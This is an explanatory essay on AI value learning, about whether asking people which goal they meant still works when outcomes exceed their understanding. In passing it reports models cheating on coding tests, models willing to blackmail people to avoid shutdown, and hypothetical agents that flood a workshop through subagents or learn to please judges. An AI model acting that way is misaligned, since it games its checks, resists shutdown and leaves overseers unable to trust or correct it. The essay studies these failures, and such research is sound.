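# Asking people what they meant when the outcome is beyond their understanding

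## Asking people which goal they meant

Value learning is the part of AI safety research that studies how a machine could learn its goal from examples, corrections or ratings instead of a written formula. Every finite set of examples fits more than one goal, so a system can match everything its makers showed it and still pursue something they never wanted in a new situation. One proposed safeguard is for the system to notice when several goals still fit and ask a person which one they meant. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed this proposal in the mid-2010s for very capable future systems, and researchers now try related methods on robots and image classifiers. The safeguard assumes that the person knows the answer, which looks like a harmless assumption in small cases.

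### Tanks or sunny days

The usual example is a story about the US Army, in which researchers trained a neural network to detect enemy tanks hiding in a forest. The network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match labelled examples, sorted the photographs very well. Then somebody noticed that all the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all the pictures of the empty forest on cloudy ones. The network had learned to recognize the weather, or perhaps only to distinguish bright pictures from dim ones.

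The story is a fable. The writer Gwern Branwen looked for a primary source for more than five years and, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collects conflicting versions going back to 1992. Branwen's best guess is that it grew out of a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, about an early tank-recognition project whose reports the Army then classified. Even the MIRI papers that use the story give different details. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) puts the tanks under cloud and the empty woods in sunshine, while *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) has Soviet tanks in the sun and American ones under cloud.

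This failure happens in practice. Taylor and colleagues relay an account from Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days. A classifier told the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) built a benchmark from errors of this type in large models that answer questions about images. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) created such a correlation on purpose by keeping only positive restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative ones that did not, which left 4,038 training examples. The resulting model predicted a positive review whenever the text mentioned ambiance.

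### What a query does

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, read the fable as a story about failing to ask what the labels meant. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, his page on the reference site Arbital, describes how a person looking over the labelled photographs might see several concepts that the labels could refer to and ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" Someone who found it easier to draw than to talk could produce new pictures that distinguish the concepts.

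Some vocabulary makes this exact. A *hypothesis* is one reading of the intended goal that fits all the examples given so far. A *divergence case* is a plan or outcome that two surviving hypotheses judge differently, and a *disambiguation query* puts such a case to somebody in order to rule a hypothesis out. Whoever answers is the *judge*, normally a person and in some experiments a weaker AI model. Here is how three hypotheses about the fable label four kinds of photograph:

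| Photograph | "Contains a tank" | "Sunny day" | "Tank or sunny day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sunny (in the training set) | yes | yes | yes |
| Empty forest, cloudy (in the training set) | no | no | no |
| Tank, cloudy | yes | no | yes |
| Empty forest, sunny | no | yes | yes |

The training set covers only the top two rows, where the columns agree, so ten thousand more photographs of the same two kinds would not show which goal was meant. If the judge sees a tank under cloud and answers yes, that rules out "sunny day". Ruling out "tank or sunny day" takes another query, about an empty forest in sunshine.

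Let *H* be the set of hypotheses that match every label so far. A divergence case is any *x* for which two members of *H* give different labels, *h*₁(*x*) ≠ *h*₂(*x*). When the judge answers *y*, the learner keeps only those *h* with *h*(*x*) = *y*. Two hypotheses that disagree about *x* cannot both match *y*, so every answer removes at least one hypothesis, even a wrong answer. If the judge mistakes the half-hidden tank for a bush, the learner discards the correct hypothesis, and nothing in the procedure detects the mistake.

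Taylor and colleagues connect this to active learning, in which a machine learning program chooses which examples a person should label. In their example, the decisive query is a picture of an American tank on a sunny day, which the program could synthesise or, more realistically, find in a large stock of unlabelled photographs. Jessica Taylor gave a simpler example in the MIRI talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A classifier trained only on house cats and dogs may have no way to infer that wild cats are cats, however well it does on its training pictures, so it ought to flag pictures of wild cats as ambiguous. For some simple sets of hypotheses, researchers have proved that a learner that asks will make no serious mistakes, provided the set contains the right hypothesis.

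Yudkowsky doubted that this was quite the same problem as active learning. Brightness is a very simple concept, so a program would probably learn it first and then try to find its exact boundary. It would show the user random pixels at intermediate levels of brightness. The user, not knowing what the program was doing, would label them all "not tanks", and the program would conclude that only fairly sunny levels of light count as tanks. The labels would be correct, but they wouldn't help the program learn to recognize tanks. It would need to detect that more than one concept fit the data before refining any of them.

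Current work does this on a small scale. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person sees an image beside an altered copy and either discards the copy or adds it to the classifier's training data, though in most of the experiments a second network, trained on cleaner data, replaced the person. The robot arm in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) identifies which features of a task its teaching data left open. If one of these is how far to stay from a human, the robot offers two movements that differ in that distance and tells the person to pay attention to it. Both the choice of question and the hint improved what the robot learned, especially when it could ask only a few questions. The hint helped even though people can easily see the gap between a robot arm and a person.

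### Tiny smiling faces

A misread goal would do less harm if the system fulfilled it in ordinary ways. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful system would not, starting from a proposal Bill Hibbard made in 2001. Hibbard suggested training a machine to recognise human happiness from smiles, voices and body language, and then building an intelligent system that acts to increase it. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* recounts Yudkowsky's reply that such a system would fill all the space it could ever reach with molecular smiley faces.

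Suppose the system controls a mass *M* of matter and uses a mass *m* for each face. It can make *M*/*m* faces, and its goal depends only on how many there are, so the best *m* is the smallest mass that can form what still counts as a smile. The faces in the examples that taught it about smiling belonged to people roughly two metres tall, but nobody thought to specify this in the goal.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the general form in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. This doesn't always happen, because a variable that doesn't affect the score could stay anywhere. The system pushes it when doing so frees matter, energy or time for the variables that do affect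 the score. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* grants that the claim is likely true when a system drives some quantity unusually high or low, but finds it less obvious when the quantity need only reach some plausible value. The post still counts minimising variance among the dangerous cases.

*Edge instantiation* is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme case that people would not recognise as what they meant. It makes ambiguity worse. A system that picked at random among all the things that count as smiles would sometimes surprise its makers, but a system that maximises tends to pick the surprising ones. A weak system may show no sign of the problem, since telling jokes may be its only way of producing smiles, and its makers will then conclude that it has understood them.

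Most of the support for edge instantiation is reasoning of this sort, and Arbital presents the idea as a hypothesis about advanced systems. In some small real cases, searches have used features nobody had considered. Soares cites a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The evolved circuit used the printed tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

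### The flooded workshop

Most people's impulse when they see a bad solution is to forbid it. Arbital illustrates this with a version of the sorcerer's apprentice. An owner tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop because its score rises with the amount of water. The owner then forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent stays under the limit by building a few small agents, which build others, and they flood the workshop.

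Capping the open-ended score may not fix the problem. Suppose the owner now awards 1 point if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so that extra water earns nothing. The agent is still maximising its expected score, and if filling the cauldron once gives a 99.9% chance of success, many copies that keep refilling it in case something goes wrong might give 99.99%.

The *nearest unblocked strategy* is the next-best extreme solution, which an optimizer takes when the best one is forbidden. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* lists three conditions for it. The system searches for whatever leads to its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list every act similar to the forbidden one, and nobody has given the system an exact criterion of value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square holds because one can check the other eight squares, so the second condition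 is not met. A ban on giving people heroin to make them happy does not hold in the same way, since a great many other substances do nearly the same thing.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on that page that reasonable people would not build a system that maximises one thing subject to a list of ad hoc penalties, because the design looks doomed. Yudkowsky expected that advanced systems would somewhere take a maximum over a rich space, whatever their builders called the design. They disagreed about how worrying this was, but neither thought that prohibitions would work.

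### Why asking looked better

Each prohibition in the workshop required somebody to foresee the failure. If the system asks instead, the person only has to recognise the failure when the system presents it. Few people would think to write "no microscopic faces" into a goal, but almost everyone would say no if the system asked whether they wanted such faces.

Soares makes roughly this case. In a training set where happy people get high ratings and suffering people get low ones, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, which cheap animatronic dolls would satisfy. Adding dolls to the low-rated examples would fix this, but the people making the training set could easily overlook something so obvious to them, and there may be many similar gaps. The system itself must therefore find the dimensions on which its data give no information and ask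 its operators about them. Soares and Benja Fallenstein had already listed this as an open problem, "ambiguity identification", in a *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which called for queries that resemble the training examples but differ along the neglected dimension.

Data leave many dimensions unspecified, but most of them do not matter. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and asks whether the happy human-shaped things need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. One answer is to let the system use what it knows about people to decide what is worth asking. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page went further, arguing that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about the new picture, so the difficulty lies in making it care. The reply was that a system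 still learning what a "user" is cannot rely on that knowledge from the start. This worry has probably lost force since 2015, because a language model trained on human writing has ample evidence that people care more about brains than about wind patterns. Such knowledge helps a system choose its questions, but does not by itself enable anyone to answer them.

Taylor and colleagues listed ambiguity identification first among eight research topics and connected it to the problem of extremes. Someone who shows a system 10,000 screwdrivers and asks for another wants a fairly average one, but an extremely tiny one may be cheaper to make. The system would avoid such extremes if it made only things that its examples mark as unambiguously screwdrivers. Yudkowsky similarly hoped that a good method for finding ambiguities would help catch edge instantiations. The method would suit the kind of AI he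 thought safest to attempt, one that carries out limited orders. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, such a system can ask its user questions before and during the job, provided it notices the ambiguity.

The same documents also raise doubts about asking people. Taylor and colleagues note that defending a classifier against edge cases requires correct labels for many "weird" examples, which people may find hard to judge. Yudkowsky's page on ambiguous inductions notes that the system refers ambiguities to the user because it lacks the data to settle them, so "all standard worries about user queries would apply". A companion page, *User querying*, lists those worries. The truly bad case may not be among the thousand that the user has time to check. The system may drift towards bad things that the user mislabels as fine. Or the subject may be impenetrable, as when AlphaGo, a program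 that plays the board game Go far better than its users, tries to explain why a move is bad. The user can then only trust the program blindly, so it might as well avoid doubtful moves without asking. Soares gives a more troubling example, in which a very capable system finds an extremely persuasive moral argument and asks its operator whether the argument is valid. If the argument is persuasive but wrong, showing it to the operator makes the operator's answer unreliable as a label.

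A query about a photograph of a tank under cloud works because a person who looks carefully can see the tank. But hypotheses about what people value might agree on every house, medicine and smile that anyone can picture, and disagree only about a technology that nobody understands. Yudkowsky uses the term *cognitive uncontainability* for cases where people cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in mind, and a strong optimizer searches among those strategies, including those that people miss. The optimizer could still find a case where the hypotheses disagree and ask its user about it. The user would still say yes or no, and the answer would still rule out a hypothesis, even if the user could not judge the case.

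## Kinds of outcome that people cannot judge

A disambiguation query is *answerable* if the judge's answer tracks what the judge would want if fully informed. The *comprehension limit* is the point beyond which a judge's answers no longer track this. A judge can reach this limit for at least five reasons. Time, teaching or help would remove only some of them.

### Five obstacles

Some outcomes are too large for a person to examine in full. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives an example in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). An AI tries to find out what a person values by showing them pictures from several possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that few people hear about. The person sees nothing wrong in the pictures and ranks that world equal to the others. If a picture does show a mass grave, it is probably a picture of a news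 broadcast, so the AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. More time would help only a little, because nobody can examine a whole world. A helper who pointed out the grave would make a much bigger difference, but the helper would already have to know that graves matter, which the AI in this example doesn't.

A judge may instead lack knowledge that somebody could teach. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays it better than any human. They searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that appear in its games but not in human ones, and kept those that a second program could learn from examples. Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted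 new puzzles. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen, which left Black's king weaker. The grandmaster called the move clever after seeing the analysis.

All four players agreed with AlphaZero more often after the lesson, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each round had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was one extra puzzle and the largest was five. One player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed a move based on the same idea afterwards. The researchers had also selected ideas for being teachable, and the players were among the strongest alive. The study therefore shows that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but provides little evidence of how much.

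Teaching takes far longer when the judge has no related concept to build on. Wentworth imagines an AI that describes its possible actions and asks people to rank them, and points out that even the idea of genetic engineering might not fit into a premodern thinker's picture of the world. Unlike the grandmasters, who already knew about bishops and weak pawns, this thinker would have to learn about cells and heredity before the question made sense, and might care about different things by the end. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack. They concede that people can have a word for something without understanding it, and that a new word works best for ideas just outside what people already know. They also argue that the gap will not close as models grow, because a machine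 that outperforms people will have more to explain. Their trials taught a language model new words for simple things such as the length and variety of its responses, so the results do not show that the method works for a concept no human has.

Teaching the judge does not help when the judge cannot see the relevant fact. Wentworth's example is a smiling face that may really be a rictus grin. People care about the person's actual state, but a picture of the face may look the same either way, just as a camera feed from a vault can look the same after a thief has taken the diamond. The judge needs better instruments or an honest report from something that can access the hidden fact.

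People can also know all the facts about an outcome and still not know whether they want it. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2021), the physicist David Deutsch and the economist Tyler Cowen discussed the *Star Trek* transporter, which takes a traveller apart and makes an exact copy somewhere else. Cowen would not step in, because he feared that he would die and a copy would live on. Deutsch thinks a person is a program running in a brain, so someone whose program starts running elsewhere has travelled there. Yet he said he did not entirely know whether he would use the machine. If an AI had to find out whether people want it to preserve their bodies or only the patterns in their brains, neither man could give it a settled answer. More facts about the machine would not help, because the story already includes them.

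Time to think or a good argument might settle the matter, though Soares's example of the persuasive but mistaken argument fully applies here. Soares also asks how a system could learn to act as intended when its operators have poor access to their own goals. In the worst case, there is no fact about what a fully informed judge would want, so no method of asking could make the query answerable.

### The sketch of an air conditioner

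Cognitive uncontainability, Yudkowsky's term used in the discussion of strong optimizers, has a weak and a strong form. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, defines the weak form relative to a person and a domain. The person loses track of the agent's strategies and cannot predict sharply what it can and can't do. Within the game, a chess program is uncontainable for a novice, but the novice knows that it will not knock the board over. The agent need not be cleverer than the person, since it may only be searching a region that people handle badly.

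This weak form causes little trouble for queries. A novice who would never have thought of a checkmate can still recognize it when the program plays it.

In the strong form, the agent uses facts that people do not know, so they would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky gives the example of somebody in the 11th century, who could understand a proposal to cool a house by running river water over nearby surfaces. The same person could not make sense of a sketch of an air conditioner without a demonstration or an explanation of how it works, though a real judge might get either or both.

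A demonstration would show the 11th-century reader within minutes that the machine cools the room. The reader could then say whether a cool room was welcome without knowing why the machine works. The demonstration would not reveal slower or more distant effects. For decades air conditioners contained chemicals that damaged the ozone layer when they leaked, and nobody sitting in a cool room could have noticed the damage. Somebody also has to build the thing before demonstrating it, and if the plan is irreversible, asking people at that point is too late.

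An explanation can come before anything happens, and it could cover the leaking chemicals as well as the cooling. *Strong uncontainability* tells the story with a 10th-century reader, who lacks background such as the relation between pressure and temperature and the way electricity drives a compressor. The reader could test part of this, since air warms up when pumped into a closed vessel, but would have to trust the person who wants to install the machine about the rest. An explanation therefore helps most when the judge can check its steps separately.

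It is unclear how common strongly uncontainable strategies would be. *Strong uncontainability* gives two main reasons to expect them: some domains, such as human psychology, are rich and only partly known, and earlier generations would have been wrong to think they had the true laws of nature. But other domains are well understood. Chemists, for example, know enough to say that no mind, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. These arguments all concern whether people could tell that a plan would *work*, not whether they could say if they wanted the result.

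### Diamonds without atoms

Problems also arise when a concept is missing from the machine's model of the world. Soares describes programmers who want a system to make diamond. They think of the world as made of atoms and label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model of the world. Later the system discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms. The tool finds no carbon anywhere. The system then rates every outcome as equally worthless, apart from a few in very unlikely theories where fundamental carbon atoms exist undetected, and it acts on those.

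People can see that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers meant by carbon. Getting a machine to work this out is the problem of *ontology identification*. An ontology is the set of things that a model represents as existing. The page "Ontology identification" describes an agent with an unlimited computer that considers only simulations of physics as people understood it around 1900, and raises the question of whether it would really fill the universe with diamond. Unlimited computing power would not obviously help, because none of the agent's simulations contains a nucleus.

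De Blanc introduced the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) and proposed a translation between models. Let *U* give a value to each state in the old model. For each state *s* in the new model, let φ(*t* | *s*) be the probability that *s* corresponds to the old state *t*. The new value of *s* is then

*U*′(*s*) = Σₜ φ(*t* | *s*) *U*(*t*).

If a new state corresponds to "diamond" (worth 1) with probability 0.9 and to "graphite" (worth 0) with probability 0.1, it is worth 0.9. De Blanc chooses φ so that the new model's prediction of an action's effect nearly matches the one obtained by translating the state into the old model, predicting the effect there and translating the result back.

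This criterion concerns only prediction, not what anybody wanted. The nuclear model distinguishes ordinary carbon from radioactive carbon-14, while the programmers' labels include only "carbon". If the translation maps both to the same state in the old model, the system will value a radioactive diamond as highly as any other, although somebody buying a ring would object. The buyer could say which diamond they wanted after a minute's explanation of radioactivity. The difficulty is getting the system to notice that its better physics raises a new question.

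Wentworth's "pointers problem" applies this to values in general. People directly observe very little of what they care about. They infer trees, cars and other people's happiness from what they see and hear, and statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. People want the things themselves, not only the belief that they have them. But the variables are part of their own picture of the world, which may be wrong. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do about this wish, or what the person would want if fully informed.

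If an AI in this position plans with the human picture of the world, its predictions may be wrong, but if it plans with its own, the things people value may not appear there at all. Wentworth thinks some cases are easier. The word "tree", for example, picks out a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and an alien that thinks very differently could find it useful. *Natural Latents* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's concepts translate into another's, and the result still holds if the conditions are only approximately met. But the theorems compare agents that make the same predictions with different internal concepts, and a judge facing an unfamiliar technology usually does not share the AI's predictions.

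### Plan, outcome and difference

Understanding a plan is different from understanding its outcome. The engineers who evolved an oscillating circuit did not expect it to work as a radio, but they could check that it oscillated. Similarly, a person can know what a theorem states and that a computer program has checked its proof without being able to follow the proof.

To answer a query, a person only needs to understand how two hypotheses differ, because the answer only has to rule one of them out. Soares gives the example of a system that asks whether happy human-shaped things need brains. The question could be about a civilisation so large and strange that nobody could describe a typical day in it, but almost anybody could still answer if one hypothesis requires brains and the other does not.

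Several of the five obstacles shrink when a query asks only about the difference between two hypotheses. People can compare "no genocide" with "no genocide in the news" even though they can't compare two entire worlds. Someone who can't tell a smile from a grin in a picture can still say that they want the real person to be happy. But the system must already hold both hypotheses, and the AI that learned only to keep mass graves off the news has no second hypothesis to ask about. The system must also describe the difference honestly, in words that mean the same to the judge as they do in its own model, which brings back the pointers problem.

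Isolating the difference can also hide something important. Brains are good to have in a happy civilisation, but if everybody were in constant pain, it would be better for the human-shaped things to have no brains. The judge's answer about brains is therefore safe only if they are roughly right about the rest of the outcome, which is the part they do not understand. Isolating the difference does not help with the transporter, because the disagreement between body and pattern is already as clear as anyone can make it. Some differences may also need a concept that the judge does not have, and whether teaching could always supply it depends on the limits of human understanding.

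### Is anything beyond explanation?

The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, suspects that people can conceive of only a small part of reality. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot conceive of a question, let alone answer one about physics. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality takes other mental tools, as basic as questions and answers, that people are equally unable to imagine. He excludes facts that people can conceive of but cannot find out, such as the number of cells in a particular dinosaur.

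Wolpert argues that because brains use a lot of energy, natural selection should have given people little more intelligence than they needed to survive on the savanna. He adds that every other species lacks the abilities to understand reality fully, which makes it likely that humans do too. He admits that this inference is crude, and it is weak evidence about the one species that has developed science. His more original argument starts from the fact that every human mathematical proof is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, which is also the form of human speech. Perhaps reality happens to fit the form that people evolved for talking to each other, or perhaps people notice only the parts that fit. Wolpert grants that his own essay also consists of such strings and that people may never be able to settle the question, though he suggests asking our more intelligent successors,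 including AI systems.

Deutsch holds the opposite view. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other. Human brains can therefore think anything that an artificial mind can, given enough speed and memory, and technology can supply both. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the discussion thread *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he responds to the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that some of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that people can make up for a lack of speed or memory with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. Any other kind of limit would mean that part of the world has no explanation, and he considers believing that equivalent to believing in the supernatural. On Conversations with Tyler,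 he said that no barrier stops people from improving their understanding of anything, though he does not claim that they will ever understand anything completely.

The science writer John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, finds Rees more scientific, since evolution shaped humans to reproduce and not to understand black holes. That makes limits plausible but does not show where they are. A commenter in the thread makes a more direct objection, that with enough paper and time they could work through an enormous calculation by hand and still have no idea what the result meant. Another commenter replied that the passages from the book do not equate computing with understanding. That is fair, but the 2019 essay does move from what a brain can emulate to what it can think, so the objection applies there. A third commenter accepted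 that a gradually enlarged brain might come to understand anything, but doubted that its owner could then explain what they had understood to their former self.

If Wolpert is right, two hypotheses about people's goals could differ only over something nobody can conceive of, and no query could show which is correct. If Deutsch is right, some explanation would always let people answer the query, but he does not say how long it would take to learn. The 11th-century reader had the same kind of brain as the engineers who built the first air conditioner, but the physics needed to understand it was about nine hundred years away.

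## The argument that questions fail when the danger begins

Nine hundred years is too long to wait for the answer to a query. The worry about asking people is that such gaps in understanding will matter most when a system becomes capable enough to do serious harm. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI published the ideas behind this worry separately, and together they form an argument with three premises:

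1. A system becomes dangerous when it searches for plans far beyond the cases in its examples.
2. The hypotheses that still fit the examples then disagree about those distant plans.
3. People cannot judge distant plans.

If all three premises hold, disambiguation queries fail when people most need them. Each premise is true of some cases, but the conclusion also requires that the dangerous plans be the ones people cannot judge, and that no easier question would have exposed the misunderstanding.

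### Dangers that people understand

A more capable system has more ways to reach its goal, and some of them look nothing like its examples. Taylor and colleagues describe a program that plays video games for points. If it finds a glitch that gives very high scores, it will exploit the glitch instead of playing the game as its programmers intended. A more capable program is better at finding glitches, so it may be less likely to win in the way the programmers want.

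Yudkowsky makes the same point about far stronger systems in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that some problems may first appear when a system could defeat the people running it. Its makers have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous, then hope that its good behaviour carries over to conditions it has never encountered.

Telling the system to settle for a good enough plan may not keep it near the familiar cases. In Arbital's example, an agent accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Filling the cauldron and stopping qualifies, but so does flooding the workshop. If one part of the agent's search happens to maximise something else, such as free disk space, it may make the agent more likely to choose the flood.

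But a plan can be extreme without being hard to understand. Arbital also warns that a system that makes people as safe as possible will reduce their freedom to zero, and almost anybody could say whether they wanted to live like that. The same is true of the flooded workshop and the microscopic smiling faces. These examples can't show how often extreme solutions are incomprehensible, because somebody had to think of each one to write it down.

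Misbehaviour in real systems has often been easy to understand too. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gives several examples in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Anthropic's model Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on tests of its code. Most models that had recently gone through heavy reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training material aimed at this kind of behaviour, and Leike reports that it has been essentially absent since Sonnet 4.5.

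Christiano generally expects dangers that people can understand to come first. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky, he argues that before any AI can overpower humanity with molecular machines, other systems will already have either killed people in more boring ways or transformed research. If he is right, danger begins while people can still judge the plans.

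Yudkowsky expects fast gains in AI capability that break many safeguards at about the same time. Christiano thinks people will have time to prepare, because developers train systems continuously as capability rises and will have useful help from AI before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. A gradual rise would give people more practice at asking questions, but wouldn't by itself help them understand more. People who have learned to prevent floods may still face a later plan that they can't follow. Questions would also do little about a model that cheats on a coding test, because it probably knows what the programmer wanted and would learn nothing new from the answer.

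### Where two hypotheses first disagree

Suppose we use a single number to measure how far a plan lies from the familiar cases. The judge answers reliably up to a distance of 10, the comprehension limit, and the agent's best plan lies at 50. If the agent describes that plan and asks whether it is what the judge meant, the answer is worthless, so the argument seems to work in this case.

Now suppose the agent has two hypotheses about its goal, "smiles" and "happiness". They disagree about the plan at distance 50, but also about a smiling doll at distance 2. The judge looks at the doll and says that it isn't what they meant. Because a hypothesis is a rule for all cases, this rules out "smiles" at every distance, including 50, without anyone having to understand the agent's best plan.

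For any two hypotheses *h*₁ and *h*₂, let *d*(*h*₁, *h*₂) be the shortest distance at which they give different labels. In this model, an answerable query can separate them whenever *d*(*h*₁, *h*₂) ≤ 10, regardless of where the best plan is. The argument therefore works only if the hypotheses agree on every plan within distance 10 and disagree only about plans farther away.

Some pairs might. Here are three rivals to "happiness", with invented distances:

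| Rival hypothesis | Nearest case where it disagrees with "happiness" | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles | A smiling doll | 2 |
| Pleasant sensations | A person on a drug that never wears off | 5 |
| Happiness, but only in minds built like human ones | A happy mind of a design nobody has yet imagined | 30 |

The judge can rule out the first two rivals by answering easy questions. The last rival matches "happiness" in the cases of the doll and the drug, so neither question rules it out, and the judge can't answer the question that would distinguish the two.

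The argument also has a stronger version. If the judge has correctly answered questions about every case up to 10, the surviving hypotheses agree on those cases and can differ only beyond them. The learner never adds hypotheses, so the nearest disagreement among the survivors can only stay where it is or move outward. Good questions therefore leave fewer useful questions that people can answer. In the table, the nearest disagreement moves from 2 to 5 to 30.

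The pattern resembles the nearest unblocked strategy. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a real case, in which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed to block a strategy, the program found a similar one that the new rules allowed.

However, a prohibition leaves the agent with the same wrong goal, whereas an answer rules out a wrong goal. Questions can therefore be enough if all the remaining goals imply the same judgment of the plan at 50. The post asks whether an AI could learn from enough example prohibitions to infer very different ones, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. If it could, a few answers about nearby cases would settle many distant ones.

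Whether this works depends on which hypotheses the learner gives weight to. One can always invent a hypothesis such as "happiness up to a distance of 10, and paperclips beyond", and there are mathematical results about hypotheses like this, which no answerable query can tell apart. A learner that prefers simple rules would give this one little weight. The hypothesis about human-like minds is harder to dismiss because some people might hold it.

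The single scale is also crude. Wentworth's ambiguous grin is a familiar sight that a judge may still misread, while Soares's question about brains is easy even for a very strange civilisation. The learner needs to find a case, at any distance along the scale, where its hypotheses disagree and the judge can see why.

### What a wrong answer costs

Real judges probably don't go from reliable to useless at a sharp line. Suppose that two hypotheses are equally likely, and that the judge gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever hypothesis is true. The average information in one answer is

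*I*(*e*) = 1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) bits.

A perfect answer to this question carries one bit. Yudkowsky notes in *AGI Ruin* that a bit can eliminate at most half the probability spread over the hypotheses, and this limits even a very intelligent learner. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and questions that split them evenly, ten perfect answers would find the right one. Mistakes raise the number quickly:

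| Error rate | Information per answer | Answers needed for near-certainty, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | about 19 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | about 84 |
| 50% | none | no number is enough |

A judge who is wrong 70% of the time gives as much information as one who is wrong 30% of the time, provided the learner knows the error rate and can therefore reverse the first judge's answers.

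The trouble starts when the learner doesn't have the judge's true error rate. Suppose it begins with even odds between two hypotheses and assumes an error rate of 10%, but the true rate is 70%. After one answer, it puts 90% confidence on the hypothesis that the answer favours, which is wrong 70% of the time. A judge who guessed at random would mislead it only half the time, and a learner that ignored the judge would at least remain unsure.

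Asking more people may make this worse. If three judges share a misunderstanding and the learner treats their answers as independent, each answer multiplies the odds of the wrong hypothesis by nine. The odds become 729 to 1, and the learner is 99.9% sure of the wrong hypothesis.

Judges do worse than guessing only when something makes the wrong answer attractive, such as a plan that looks good in every way they can check. Yudkowsky argues that we should expect such errors because human raters make systematic mistakes rather than random ones. A learner that predicts their answers as accurately as possible will learn the mistakes too. It may settle on the hypothesis "whatever the judge would approve", which fits every answer the judge gives, right or wrong. Christiano agrees with much of this. He writes that even if the data came from people trying to be nice, an AI would be more likely to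 eventually imitate the process that produced the data than to learn to be nice in general.

A sensible learner would trust people's answers less as the cases became stranger, and would ignore them once the error rate reached 50%. That would prevent false confidence, but the learner would need to know roughly where people stop understanding the cases, and it may not be able to tell that from the answers alone. Experiments with human judges have measured some real error rates, usually on tasks where the experimenters already knew the right answer.

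### Is checking easier than doing?

The premise that people cannot judge distant plans has caused the most disagreement. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky defends it by considering a pivotal act, his term for a feat large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues that since nobody can do this today, a plan for it would have to use facts people don't know, so they couldn't work out all its results. He also argues that an AI is much weaker than people in any field where they can fully follow its plans in advance. He concludes that there is no plan for saving the world that people could check first and then safely use.

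Christiano considers this probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He replies that in practical research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain", though he adds that his main hopes for alignment do not depend on this. Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but hardly any time to check, and a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

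Leike defended the same principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI. Shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers can assess work in much less time than it took to do. His best figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

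This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree about 63% of the time. Committees can also agree and both be wrong. The figures do show that reviewers can learn something about a paper from a short review, but not that they would catch a mistake somebody had hidden.

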